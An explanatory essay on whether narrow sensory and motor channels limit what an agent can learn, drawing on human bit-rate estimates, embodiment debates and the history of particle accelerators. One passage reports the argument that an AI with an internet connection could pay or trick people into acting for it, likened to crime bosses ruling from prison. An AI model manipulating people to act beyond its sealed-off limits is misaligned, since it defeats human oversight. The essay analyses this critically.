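# Does a narrow interface to the world limit the knowledge an agent can generate?

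## What is the argument, and what would have to be true for it to work?

An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. The channels it uses to do this vary widely. A person has eyes, ears, skin, hands and a voice, while a computer program may only receive and produce text. Philosophers, physicists and AI researchers disagree about how much narrow channels limit what an agent can find out.

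Human beings are the obvious test case. People affect the world mostly with their hands and their speech, and both are slow. *Life in the Slow Lane*, by Angle, cites an estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that a person selects one of roughly a thousand possible actions each second. Yet people have built particle accelerators, which use electric fields to drive charged particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them into a target or each other. By recording what comes out of these collisions with detectors, physicists have learned a good deal about what matter is made of. This might suggest that what people can learn depends almost entirely on their brains and hardly at all on their hands.

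An agent's *interface* is everything through which it receives signals from the world and acts on it: its sensors, its actuators (the parts that move or change something) and the channels connecting these to the agent. A *bit* is the information an agent gains by ruling out one of two equally likely possibilities, so picking one action out of about a thousand (2^10) takes ten bits. *Bandwidth* is the number of bits per second an interface can carry, measured separately for input and output. In the blog post *Interface bound agents #3*, which applies control theory to the question, billjackson7 puts a single servo motor at the narrow end of the scale and a physical body, or full text and audio, at the wide end.

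*Agency* is the capacity to bring about chosen effects, including new knowledge. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) divides it into seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. None of these is a measure of physical strength or bandwidth, although representation requires some sensing. *Embodiment* is having a physical body through which one senses and acts.

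*Intelligence* needs a more careful definition, because a loose one would make the argument trivial. *AI Alignment and Interfaces*, a forum post, repeats Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. On that definition, saying that intelligence limits what an agent can achieve is close to saying that its ability to achieve things limits what it can achieve. For the argument to have any content, intelligence must mean something narrower, namely how well an agent turns the information it has into predictions, explanations and plans.

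### The argument in steps

1. Human interfaces are narrow.
2. Human beings have generated vast knowledge all the same. Particle accelerators are an example.
3. So a narrow interface does not prevent an agent from generating vast knowledge.
4. So what limits such an agent is mainly its intelligence.

This argument is a reconstruction and does not belong to any particular author. The closest published argument is in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he helped found that is concerned with risks from advanced AI. Yudkowsky imagines how early humans would have looked to an observer who knew only teeth, claws and venom. Their fingers were too weak to break a tree and far too big to handle DNA, and their bodies could not produce enough heat to melt metal. The observer would have laughed at the idea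 that they would one day set off nuclear explosions or edit genes. Yudkowsky then challenges the reader to explain why an AI without a robot body could do nothing interesting over the internet. His example concerns the weakness and coarseness of human bodies, whereas step 1 concerns their slowness, which is a different kind of narrowness. A particle accelerator is a good example for both, since hands are too slow to specify such a machine quickly and much too large to touch a proton.

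The physicist David Deutsch makes a related and stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that people are "universal explainers". According to Fourmilab's review of the book, this means the human mind can in principle explain everything, either by persisting in conjecture and criticism or by building the instruments and computers it needs. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Naval (2023), Deutsch compares human thought with biological evolution. The bombardier beetle squirts boiling water at its enemies, an ability that could evolve gradually because even lukewarm water is of some use. No species has evolved the ability to make campfires, because a partly functional campfire is useless. People can think their way past such useless intermediate stages.

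Deutsch's view supports step 3 but is hard to reconcile with step 4. If every person can already explain anything that has an explanation, more intelligence might make an agent faster without expanding what it can explain. Deutsch tells Naval that no form of knowledge creation is more powerful than the human one, and that if people fail to solve their problems, their own bad choices will be the cause. He defends the first claim by arguing that anything more powerful would amount to the supernatural. That does not seem to follow, at least if "more powerful" includes "faster". It is also not clear that he means a mind without hands. Gervet's summary, *David Deutsch's worldview*, describes human bodies, brains included, as what can convert anything into anything that the laws of nature allow.

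### What "limit" can mean

Whether steps 3 and 4 are true depends on the kind of limit. A *rate limit* makes knowledge arrive more slowly. In billjackson7's example, a robot has to place ten objects on an 8 by 8 grid. Each object needs three bits for its row and three for its column, so the arrangement takes sixty bits. A robot that can send one bit per second needs at least a minute, however clever it is, but it does finish the task.

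A *ceiling* is a level that the agent never passes, however long it has. *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer chaotropy, gives an example using film of a real double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which moves chaotically). Equations fitted to some of the film could predict the motion in the rest for a median of 0.91 seconds from a single measured starting state. chaotropy then ran the same equations from two starting states too similar for the camera to distinguish, and the runs diverged after 1.40 seconds. A better model could therefore extend the forecast by about half a second at most. A camera ten times sharper might extend it to about 2.5 seconds. This is one person's analysis, and it assumes that the camera's errors are random from frame to frame. The ceiling also applies only to forecasts from one snapshot, and doesn't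 limit what an agent can learn about the general laws of pendulums.

A *bar* prevents an agent from gaining one kind of knowledge but not others. An agent that samples sound once per second can pick up slow Morse code, as billjackson7 points out, but it cannot recover speech, which lies between about 300 and 3,400 cycles per second, however long it listens. Raising the rate to 8,000 samples per second gives the same agent telephone-quality sound and removes the bar.

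A rate limit can become a bar when the world keeps changing. If vibration shakes the robot's objects off their squares within about ten seconds, a robot that needs a minute to arrange them will never finish. Much of the disagreement about minds and interfaces comes from switching between these senses. chaotropy's title describes a ceiling, for instance, but the closing argument is that artificial scientists who think a million times faster would still have to run experiments at the speed of physical reality, which is a point about rate. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly concede that the need for data may constrain how quickly an AI can act. They add that the constraint is probably weaker than it looks, because Einstein got so far on so little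 data.

The accelerator example shows that human hands and senses neither cap knowledge below the present level of physics nor permanently prevent people from learning about the subatomic world. It doesn't show how much, if at all, they slowed progress. Wider interfaces might have brought people to the same point in a tenth of the time, or made no difference.

"Knowledge" in step 2 covers three things that a narrow interface affects differently. A mathematician can check a proof against its axioms using only text. Facts about the physical world have to come from measurements, though an agent can read about a measurement someone else made. The third is knowing how to do something, such as welding a joint that holds a vacuum, and it is an open question how much of that can be put into words. An accelerator requires all three. If a text-only agent proved a great many theorems, that would be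 evidence for step 3 as it applies to proofs, but not as it applies to physical facts or practical skills.

### Whose interface, and does it stay the same?

The argument changes subject between steps 1 and 2, from a person with a narrow interface to a civilisation with vast knowledge. Nobody has built a large accelerator alone. Ten thousand people acting at ten bits per second each put out 100,000 bits per second in total, in ten thousand places at once. Yudkowsky gives this kind of distinction little weight. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he writes that the practical consequences are the same whether one imagines a hundred agents or a single one, so long as the whole behaves coherently from outside. That is reasonable for predicting what a system will do, but less reasonable for working out how much a narrow channel can carry, because the hundred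 agents have a hundred channels.

People also change their interfaces. billjackson7 tells a story, with a warning that it may be apocryphal, about German submarines in the Second World War that recorded their radio messages and sent them speeded up in a short burst. Allied operators who transcribed by ear could not write the bursts down until they began to record them too and play them back slowly. The recorder made the signal usable without improving the operators' hearing. Accelerators and their detectors similarly expand the kinds of information that can reach physicists without increasing the physicists' own bandwidth.

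The example supports step 3 for agents that can extend their interfaces, but it is very little evidence about an agent whose interface stays fixed. People who argue from human achievements to AI are usually thinking of agents that can extend theirs. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the same book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI with an internet connection could pay, trick or ask people to act for it, and they compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, a forum post, points out that people already operate factories, control robots and perform surgery remotely. But these cases all depend on people or machines that can already act for the agent, such as a prisoner's visitors or a surgeon's robot. The first humans had no such help, and a sealed-off agent wouldn't have it either.

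### From step 3 to step 4

The single example of accelerators is enough to show that something is possible, as step 3 requires, but not to show what matters most, as step 4 requires. Accelerators also took a long time, many people, rare materials and institutions to coordinate the work, and any of these might have been the limiting factor. To show that it was intelligence, we would want cases in which intelligence varies and the other factors stay roughly the same.

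The usual comparison is with chimpanzees, which have eyes and grasping hands but no physics. Yudkowsky uses it in the MIRI reply, where he says that big gaps in cognitive ability go with big gaps in the power to shape the environment. This is good evidence that intelligence is necessary, but comparing humans with earlier humans gives a different answer. Our species is some 300,000 years old and has smelted metal for less than 10,000 of those years. Hands changed little over that period, and brains probably didn't change enough to explain the difference, but the stock of tools and techniques grew, as did the number of people who shared them. Chollet makes the general point in a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. He says that the bottleneck to our intelligence is currently the environment rather than the brain, and that most human intelligence is in our civilisation.

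A defender of step 4 can reply that the other ingredients are themselves products of intelligence. Yudkowsky makes this point in the earlier MIRI essay. He says people ask where an AI would get money as if the first humans had found banknotes lying about, when in fact our species invented money. He would presumably say the same of steel and universities. This seems right, and it makes step 4 fairly strong as a claim about ceilings: given long enough, an intelligent species can make most of what it lacks. But humans took roughly 300,000 years. As a claim about rates, step 4 also needs the premise that a more intelligent agent could have done it much faster. The history of accelerators can't establish that, because it happened only once and with one kind of mind. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* raises the corresponding doubt about the future. People have thought hard about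 how capable AIs might become and much less about how difficult the technologies are, and a nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe, whoever is doing the work.

### The embodiment objection

Other critics say the argument misdescribes human beings as minds that happen to use a slow channel. Humans have bodies, and these critics say the bodies did much of what step 4 credits to intelligence. This objection has at least three versions.

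*Thought needs a body.* Chollet doubts that a human brain placed in an octopus would survive more than a few days, because the brain has built-in assumptions about hands, a mouth and eyes on a moving head. If he is right, it may not be possible to give the same intelligence a narrower interface. Yudkowsky answers in the MIRI reply that the motor cortex may well be that specialised, but general learning is not. People controlling an octopus-like robot from a console would probably learn to drive it, as they learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. This is a fair answer about new bodies, but it doesn't settle whether a mind could do without a body, since the people at the console grew up with hands.

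*Learning needs a body.* On this version of the argument, a mind might run without a body once it is formed but could not have formed without one. *The Misunderstood Role of the Physical World*, another forum post, calls sensory input necessary, though not sufficient, for human-level AI. In *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis in logic, Miller (2025) cites Jean Piaget's view that infants gain understanding by handling objects, and argues that high-level agency requires the ability to sense and manipulate the world. A robot with suitable sensors could meet that requirement. Chai and Railton likewise treat action as a primary way of learning, but one of their main examples is AlphaZero, a program that became a champion at chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero had no body, so an agent can learn by acting without one, at least when its world is a board game. Some philosophers go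 further and hold that symbols must be connected to things outside them, but not necessarily through a body.

*Building and experimenting need skilled bodies.* A bodiless agent might think and learn perfectly well and still have been unable to produce an accelerator, because somebody had to machine the parts and notice when a seal was leaking. Read (2024) opens *Robot Dexterity*, a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, with the statement that "Modern civilisation was built by human hands" and adds that much physical work still depends on their dexterity. This version weakens the accelerator example most, because it is an objection to step 1. A hand may be narrow in bits per second and still be an excellent actuator, with fine control, a sense of touch and the ability to use almost any tool. If so, people never had a minimal interface, and their achievements are weaker evidence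 than they seem of what an agent with one could do.

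## How narrow is the human connection to the world?

The figure of ten bits per second, or one choice among a thousand possible actions each second, comes from Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, 2024). They calculated bit rates from speeds that others had recorded over most of a century for typists, gamers, memory champions and laboratory volunteers, and ran no new experiments on people.

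To do this, they ask how uncertain an observer would be about what somebody will do in the next second. An unconscious person is easy to predict and someone playing tennis is not. Shannon's entropy measures this uncertainty:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log2 p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a, and the sum runs over all the actions the person might take. The result is highest when all the actions are equally likely.

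The formula gives a definite answer only once someone decides what counts as a different action. Measuring the movement of a scratching finger in microns rather than centimetres gives a higher entropy, although the person is doing nothing more. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by considering only behaviour with a definite task. For a typist copying a manuscript, pressing a different key is a different action, but pressing the same key a millisecond later is noise. They then subtract H(A|C), the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. This remainder is zero for a typist who makes no mistakes.

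### Converting behaviour into bits

An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. It is tempting to treat each keystroke as a free choice among all the keys, which on a board of 32 keys would be worth five bits, for a total of 50 bits per second. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character adds only about one bit. So the typist's rate is:

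2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists do seem to depend on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

The table shows how Zheng and Meister convert some other activities.

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
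| Moving the forearm rapidly between targets | Best performance over about 20 seconds | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of about 2^65 arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft at the height of a battle | 1,000 actions a minute at one bit each | 16.7 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | One of about 2^226 orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
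| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second at one bit each | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | About two objects, out of a thousand familiar ones, in half a second | 30–50 |

These rates differ by a factor of ten, so "ten bits per second" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. At least one of the conversions also looks wrong. Zheng and Meister put the best Tetris players at about 7 bits per second, based on 36 possible placements for a piece and three or four pieces a second. But choosing among 36 placements takes 5.2 bits, so the rate should be between 16 and 21. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing at targets with an ordinary mouse averaged between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second, which is lower than either Tetris figure. All these rates are far below those of an old dial-up modem, which carried up to about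 50,000 bits per second.

Published estimates of the information rate of speech differ by a factor of three. Zheng and Meister calculate 13 bits per second from a pace of 160 words a minute, which is recommended for instructional narration. They also cite a 2019 study of recordings in 17 languages, in which Coupé and colleagues found a rate of about 39 bits per second. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on working memory in speech, describes the pattern behind the higher figure: speakers produce around six syllables a second, and languages with faster syllables pack less information into each, so all of them convey roughly 35 to 40 bits per second.

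The gap exists mainly because the higher figure includes much of the redundancy that the lower one removes. A listener who has heard the start of a sentence can guess much of what comes next, and whatever they can guess adds no information. Zheng and Meister point out that the 2019 study acknowledges this in its methods section, so the true rate must be below 39 bits per second. Pace may explain some of the remaining gap, because instructional narration is slower than much ordinary talk.

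### What the estimate leaves out

The ten bits don't include the control a typist needs to sit upright and hold their wrists at the right height. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he thought the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

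Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, has made a rough estimate of the information needed to describe the body's movements. It takes 14 major joint groups, allows each ten positions, and samples them ten times a second. Picking one of ten positions takes about 3.3 bits, so describing posture alone would take about 465 bits per second. This assumes that each joint's position is independent of the other joints and of its own previous position. Real joints move smoothly and together, so their recent positions largely predict their current ones, which should lower the figure. But the company notes that ten positions is a coarse scale, since people can control many joints to within a degree.

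Zheng and Meister accept that the body handles far more than ten bits per second. They distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast signals from millions of receptors and to millions of muscle fibres, from an "inner brain", which combines a few relevant bits with memories and goals to decide what to do. Their estimate applies to the inner brain. It counts fine movement when the task demands it, as in the forearm experiments by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which still gave 10 to 12 bits per second. Those experiments are only a partial answer, because a machinist's hands do much more than move between two targets. Zheng and Meister themselves say that for an activity like dancing, the rate would be hard even to define.

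The omission matters for the objection that building accelerators required manual skill. People make many fine adjustments without deciding on each one, and those adjustments still pass through the interface.

Another objection is that the images crossing the retina every day may teach the brain a great deal that people cannot report. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which partly reorganised their visual cortex. Allowing for head movements, the kittens saw edge orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Even if their brains absorbed this change perfectly, they learned log2(180/40), or about two bits.

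This is a good answer for simple statistics of that kind, but it is less convincing for everything people learn without noticing, such as how wet clay behaves under the fingers, because nobody has shown that those regularities are equally simple. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning could in principle get around the limit, but they have seen no convincing proposal for how.

### The hands or the mind behind them

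The limit of ten bits per second might come from the fingers or from thinking itself. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with both authors, Meister says that neither the fingers nor the larynx are a tight bottleneck, because people also take in information at about ten bits per second. His best evidence is the blindfolded Rubik's cube, where the record holder spent 5.5 seconds inspecting the cube and a little over 7 seconds solving it. If his fingers had been the main constraint, he should have been able to inspect the cube much faster than he solved it. Memory contests also support Meister's view, since contestants memorise the digits or cards before reporting them. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit.

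Widening the interface would test whether it limits human output. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to connect brains to computers at high bandwidth because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about ten bits per second, and that he could just use a telephone. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) treats the telephone remark as half a joke and argues more carefully that a better implant might make communication faster and more reliable, but that the rate at which it accomplishes tasks may only approach that of a phone call.

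The implants that Zheng and Meister review are too slow to test this. One that decodes intended handwriting reached 90 characters a minute, which is 1.5 bits per second. Slow devices do show that a bad enough interface becomes the bottleneck. The people who reached about five bits per second with a mouse reached less than half a bit per second with Brainfingers, a brain-computer interface.

If Zheng and Meister are right, humans are not the kind of example the argument needs. Step 1 suggests a mind with much more to express than its hands can deliver, but on their account the mind and the hands are about evenly matched. Human history would then show what slow decision-makers can do with interfaces that suit them. It would be weaker evidence about an agent that thinks far faster than it can act. Deliberate human output is narrow whether the limit lies in the mind or the hands.

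At ten bits per second, the total over a lifetime is small. Sixteen waking hours a day gives 576,000 bits, and 70 years of such days gives about 15 billion bits, or 1.8 gigabytes. High-definition video streams at about five million bits per second, so that much data would last about 49 minutes. The true total is lower, since hardly anyone works at the pace of a fast typist all day.

Zheng and Meister similarly estimate how much a person could take in and remember. Someone who learned around the clock for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They describe this as learning at the pace of a champion card memoriser, but the figure matches a rate of ten bits per second, and the champion's 17.7 bits per second would give about 7 gigabytes. They put the upper bound on what the brain's synapses could store at about 50 terabytes, so storage space does not limit the total.

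The total number of bits limits how many choices a person can make, but not what effects each choice has. Approving the design of a magnet might take a physicist as many bits as ordering lunch.

### The input side

Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of human vision starting with the cones, the retinal cells used for daytime vision. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts with about one millivolt of noise, so it can take roughly 100 distinguishable levels, and it can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel then gives log2(100²) × 20, or about 270 bits per second. An eye has six million cones, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. The retina compresses this signal before sending it through the optic nerve, which has a million fibres. Each fibre fires at most about 50 times a second under strong stimulation and carries about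 two bits each time, so the nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second.

The optic nerve can carry information about ten million times as fast as a typist produces it, and the cones more than a hundred million times as fast. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because it compares the eye's capacity under ideal conditions with only the information in behaviour that matters to a task. Counting muscles the way Zheng and Meister count cones would make the output look much higher too.

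They also argue that people use almost none of the information that reaches their senses. The feeling of seeing sharply in every direction is an illusion, because resolution falls steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze. Dinner guests who close their eyes and try to describe the table discover how little they took in. Only about ten bits per second get through, which might suggest that human input is narrow as well.

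But people can change which ten bits get through from moment to moment. Meister's example in The Transmitter is a driver who looks back and forth between the mirrors and the speedometer and needs different information from each. An agent with a wide channel can choose what matters after the signal arrives, but if the channel carries only ten bits, somebody else has to choose beforehand.

Zheng and Meister propose helping blind people with a computer that watches the scene through a camera and describes it aloud, instead of with electrodes implanted in the eye. Speech is a narrow channel, but it would often be enough. The computer still needs the full camera image, and it has to select what the listener would find important. This is manageable when the listener wants to find a chair, but harder in research, where the important detail may be one that nobody thought to mention.

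The bandwidth of vision also supports a popular comparison between children and language models. A four-year-old who has been awake twelve hours a day has had about 63 million seconds of vision. At 100 million bits per second, one optic nerve could have carried about 790 terabytes. Ten trillion words of text, at six characters a word including the space and one byte per character, would take up 60 terabytes. On these numbers, the child has received about thirteen times as much data as a model trained on that text.

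The comparison assumes that the two kinds of data are about equally redundant. Visual data is highly redundant, since most of what the eye sees at any moment was there a moment before. The bit rate of compressed high-definition video gives a rough idea of what remains once some of this repetition is removed. At that rate, the child's four years of visual data shrink to 39 terabytes. The text shrinks to about 7.5 terabytes at Shannon's one bit per character. The child still has about five times as much data, but video compression doesn't remove the repetition from seeing the same kitchen every day. Better compression could put the text ahead. However, repetition has some value to a learner. A child who sees cups fall a hundred times gets very little new information from the last fall, but has better reason to think that cups always fall.

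### Is there an interface at all?

Counting the bits that cross the boundary between mind and world makes sense only if there is such a boundary, and the philosopher John Haugeland doubted that there was. His essay *Mind embodied and embedded* rejects Descartes's picture of a mind that could exist complete in itself. It argues for an "intimacy" of mind, body and world so close that it undermines the distinction between them.

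Andy Clark (2007) explains in *Re-Inventing Ourselves* that bandwidth is central to Haugeland's argument. Haugeland divides a system into components at its interfaces, which he defines as points of contact where the interaction is well defined, reliable and relatively simple. He says perception is instead a tightly coupled, high-bandwidth exchange that varies with the task. On this view, no interface separates people from their surroundings, so it makes no sense to describe their connection to the world as a narrow interface.

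Clark agrees with much of this account of perception. In one of his examples, a baseball player catches a fly ball without seeming to calculate where it will land. The player runs so that the ball's path looks straight against the background, and keeps adjusting by sight until he reaches it. But Clark denies that an interface has to be simple or narrow. Computers in a very fast network exchange huge amounts of data, but they are still separate machines because anyone can unplug one at a definite point and connect another in its place. He thinks a point of contact is an interface if it is reliable and well defined.

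This seems right, and it means that we can't infer a connection's bandwidth from the word "interface". In a footnote, Clark goes further and doubts that the kind of perception Haugeland had in mind is high-bandwidth at all, though he adds that there is no uncontroversial way to measure bandwidth. His own example supports the doubt, because the player is in constant contact with the ball but needs to track little more than how much its path is bending, which need not take many bits.

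Clark also describes a device that turned images from a head-mounted camera into gentle pressure from a grid of blunt pins on a blind person's back. With practice, users could recognise faces, and could bat a ball rolling off a table with over 95% accuracy. Such a grid carries far less information than an optic nerve, so some tasks that people normally do by sight need much less than the eye's full capacity. However, it seems to have been crucial that users controlled the camera and could find out how the signals changed as they moved it.

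Step 1 is therefore well supported for deliberate output, where the highest measured rates are about a few tens of bits per second, but it is doubtful for input. The people who built accelerators acted slowly, but they could look at anything within view and pick out what mattered, so their success is weak evidence about an agent whose input and output are both narrow.

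## How did people with such narrow interfaces build particle accelerators?

Today's largest particle accelerators descend from a device about as wide as a hand. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the cyclotron, and his graduate student M. Stanley Livingston did much of the work to build it. In *The History of the Cyclotron*, Livingston recalls asking Lawrence for a thesis topic in the summer of 1930. By January 1931, according to the American Institute of Physics's online history *The First Cyclotron*, they had a machine 4.5 inches across that gave hydrogen ions an energy of 80,000 electronvolts. An *electronvolt* is the energy a proton gains by crossing a gap of one volt.

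They needed only 1,800 volts to do this, or about a thousand according to Berkeley Lab (2001), the laboratory Lawrence founded. They used the same voltage many times. A cyclotron is a flat, round vacuum chamber containing two hollow D-shaped electrodes with a gap between them. A magnet bends the paths of charged particles into circles, so they keep coming back to the gap, and an alternating voltage pushes them each time they cross it. At 1,800 volts a crossing, the particles reach 80,000 electronvolts after about 44 crossings, or 22 turns.

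The voltage has to reverse in step with the particles, far faster than anyone could work a switch. Fortunately, every turn takes the same time. A particle of mass m, charge q and speed v in a magnetic field B moves in a circle of radius r = mv/(qB), so the time for one turn is:

T = 2πr/v = 2πm/(qB)

A particle's speed doesn't affect how long each orbit takes, because a faster particle moves in a proportionately larger circle. The voltage can therefore alternate at a fixed frequency as the particle spirals outwards. For protons in a field of one tesla, that frequency is about 15 million cycles per second. If the operator sets the frequency and the field correctly, billions of protons stay in step with the voltage without anyone steering them individually.

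### From the cyclotron to the Large Hadron Collider

At speeds well below that of light, doubling a cyclotron's radius without changing the field quadruples the energy it can reach, so Lawrence had good reason to want bigger magnets. On 3 August 1931 someone at the laboratory telegraphed him that Livingston had "obtained 1,100,000 volt protons" with a machine 11 inches across.

Relativity created the next problem. A particle close to the speed of light responds to a push as if it had become heavier, so each turn takes longer and the particle falls out of step with the voltage. *LRL Accelerators, The 184-Inch Synchrocyclotron*, a booklet from Lawrence's laboratory, explains that operators can solve this by lowering the frequency as the particles gain energy. The timing doesn't have to be perfect, because of *phase stability*. A particle with slightly too much energy takes longer to go round,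 reaches the gap late, when the voltage has started to fall, and gets a smaller push. A particle with too little energy arrives early and gets a larger one. The laboratory confirmed the effect on its 37-inch cyclotron before relying on it in the 184-inch machine, which first ran in November 1946. That machine had at most 20,000 volts on its electrodes, so accelerating deuterons (nuclei of heavy hydrogen) to 190 million electronvolts took at least 9,500 pushes.

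A cyclotron's magnet has to cover the whole disc in which the particles spiral. According to Berkeley Lab, Lawrence expected the magnet of the 184-inch cyclotron to weigh 3,000 tons or more. In a *synchrotron*, the operators strengthen the magnetic field as the particles gain energy. This keeps the particles on a ring of fixed radius, so the magnets only have to surround the ring.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a synchrotron 27 kilometres around at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It sends two beams of protons in opposite directions and makes them collide inside detectors. The last proton collisions of its third run took place on 16 May 2026 (CERN Courier, *The LHC completes its third run*, 2026), and the machine is now shut for a four-year upgrade.

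| Machine | Date | Size | Energy per particle (electronvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working cyclotron | January 1931 | 4.5 inches across | 80,000 |
| Larger cyclotron | August 1931 | 11 inches across | 1.1 million |
| Synchrocyclotron | November 1946 | 184 inches across | 190 million |
| LHC, third run | 2022–2026 | 27 kilometres around | 6.8 trillion |

### What each machine owed to earlier ones

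Lawrence built on other people's work. Livingston (1959), in *Part I, History of the cyclotron*, traces the idea to a 1928 experiment by Rolf Wideröe, a Norwegian engineer who used one alternating voltage to push ions twice. The cyclotron also needed a voltage that alternated millions of times a second, and by 1930 radio engineers knew how to produce one. Lawrence had tinkered with radios as a teenager, according to *June 1931*, a short history from the American Physical Society. The Federal Telegraph Company, a radio firm, made the magnet for the successor to the 4.5-inch machine.

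The materials could be ordinary. Berkeley Lab describes Lawrence's first cyclotron model, from 1930, as a "pie-shaped concoction of glass, sealing wax and bronze". It also used a kitchen chair and a clothes tree wound with wire. There is some doubt that this model worked, according to the laboratory's 2001 account. But even a crude cyclotron needs a good vacuum, a strong magnet and a steady oscillator, and each had its own history of development.

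The 184-inch machine drew on earlier machines and new theory. Lawrence's success with a 60-inch cyclotron in 1939 helped him raise $1,225,000. Work started in August 1940 on a design meant to reach 100 million electronvolts. The theory of phase stability came before the machine was finished and helped it reach almost twice that energy.

CERN built the LHC in the tunnel it had dug for LEP, an earlier collider that ran until 2000. The LHC's detectors also depend on the computer industry, since ordinary commercial processors do much of the data selection.

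The historian Peter Galison argues in *Image and Logic* that instruments deserve their own history, alongside those of theory and experiment. The blog post *Ethnography of high-energy physics* (2025) summarises his view. The development of accelerators supports it, since a physicist in 1900 who had the equation for the cyclotron would still have lacked a convenient source of the alternating voltage the machine needs.

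### Amplification and tool-making

People who act at about ten bits per second can run particle accelerators partly because a small signal can release a large store of energy. Scientific American's *Fast Facts & Curiosities* gives the design figures for an LHC beam as up to 2,808 bunches of up to 100 billion protons each. At 6.8 trillion electronvolts per proton, a full beam carries about 300 million joules, enough to bring about 900 litres of water to the boil. Pressing a key takes about a thousandth of a joule, so an operator who dumps the beam with a keypress releases about 300 billion times as much energy as their finger supplies.

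A signal can only select among effects that somebody has already prepared. A switch with two positions carries at most one bit, whether it controls a lamp or a collider, and somebody first had to build the power station and connect the wires. Amplification therefore compensates for people's limited strength better than for the limited speed at which they can send signals.

Tools help with slowness because they preserve decisions that people made earlier. A lathe guides its cutting edge along a straight line, so the machinist doesn't have to correct every wobble. Its builder solved that problem once for everyone who uses it. A good lathe can also make parts for a better lathe. Copying a design further reduces the number of decisions people have to make. The LHC has more than a thousand nearly identical bending magnets, so its engineers could work out one design and have factories repeat it.

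This is why people with an interface of ten bits per second achieved so much more in 1994, when CERN's council approved the LHC, than in the Stone Age. They still needed skill to use their tools, and how much of that skill people can put into words is a separate question.

### Reading what nobody can sense

A wider interface also needs better input, because people can't see or feel a proton. Livingston detected protons with a galvanometer, which moves a spot of light along a scale when a current flows. He later recalled watching the spot swing across as protons of a million electronvolts reached the collector. APS's *University of California, Berkeley* dates this to January 1932, five months after the telegram. He used the position of that one spot to measure a beam of about a hundredth of a microampere, or some 60 billion protons a second.

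The LHC's two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, do something similar on a much larger scale. *Observation of a New Particle* (2012), the ATLAS collaboration's paper announcing the Higgs boson, describes the layout of ATLAS. The detector's inner layers record the tracks of charged particles in a magnetic field, which bends the tracks of higher-momentum particles less. Calorimeters around these layers absorb most particles and measure their energy. Muons, heavier relatives of the electron, pass through the calorimeters and leave tracks in the outer layers.

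During the LHC's third run, bunches of protons crossed inside each of these detectors about 30 million times a second on average, with around 60 collisions at each crossing. The ATLAS web page *Trigger and Data Acquisition* gives a maximum of 1.7 billion collisions a second, which produce more than 60 terabytes of data each second. That is too much to store, so ATLAS discards nearly all of it in two stages, which *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (2024) describes.

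Custom electronics make the first selection, using coarse information from the calorimeters and muon detectors. They have less than 2.5 microseconds for each crossing. Up to a hundred more crossings can happen in that time, so the detector has to store their data temporarily. At most 100,000 crossings a second pass this stage.

Software running on about 56,000 processor cores then reconstructs the surviving events in more detail, with about half a second of one core's time available for each. The software examines promising regions of the detector first, and drops an event as soon as it has failed every test. On average it keeps about 3,000 events a second, compared with 1,200 in the LHC's second run. Each event kept is less than 2 megabytes after compression, so the data rate falls from 60 terabytes a second to less than 6 gigabytes a second. CMS works in much the same way. *Performance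 of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) reports up to 110,000 events a second after the first stage and a few thousand after the second.

Physicists keep data from only about one crossing in 10,000, and they have to decide beforehand what will count as interesting. They write a "menu" of conditions, such as an isolated electron or muon with momentum perpendicular to the beam above roughly 25 billion electronvolts. The first stage of selection at ATLAS can apply up to 512 such conditions. If a new kind of particle met none of them, the detector might register it a million times and the physicists would probably never know.

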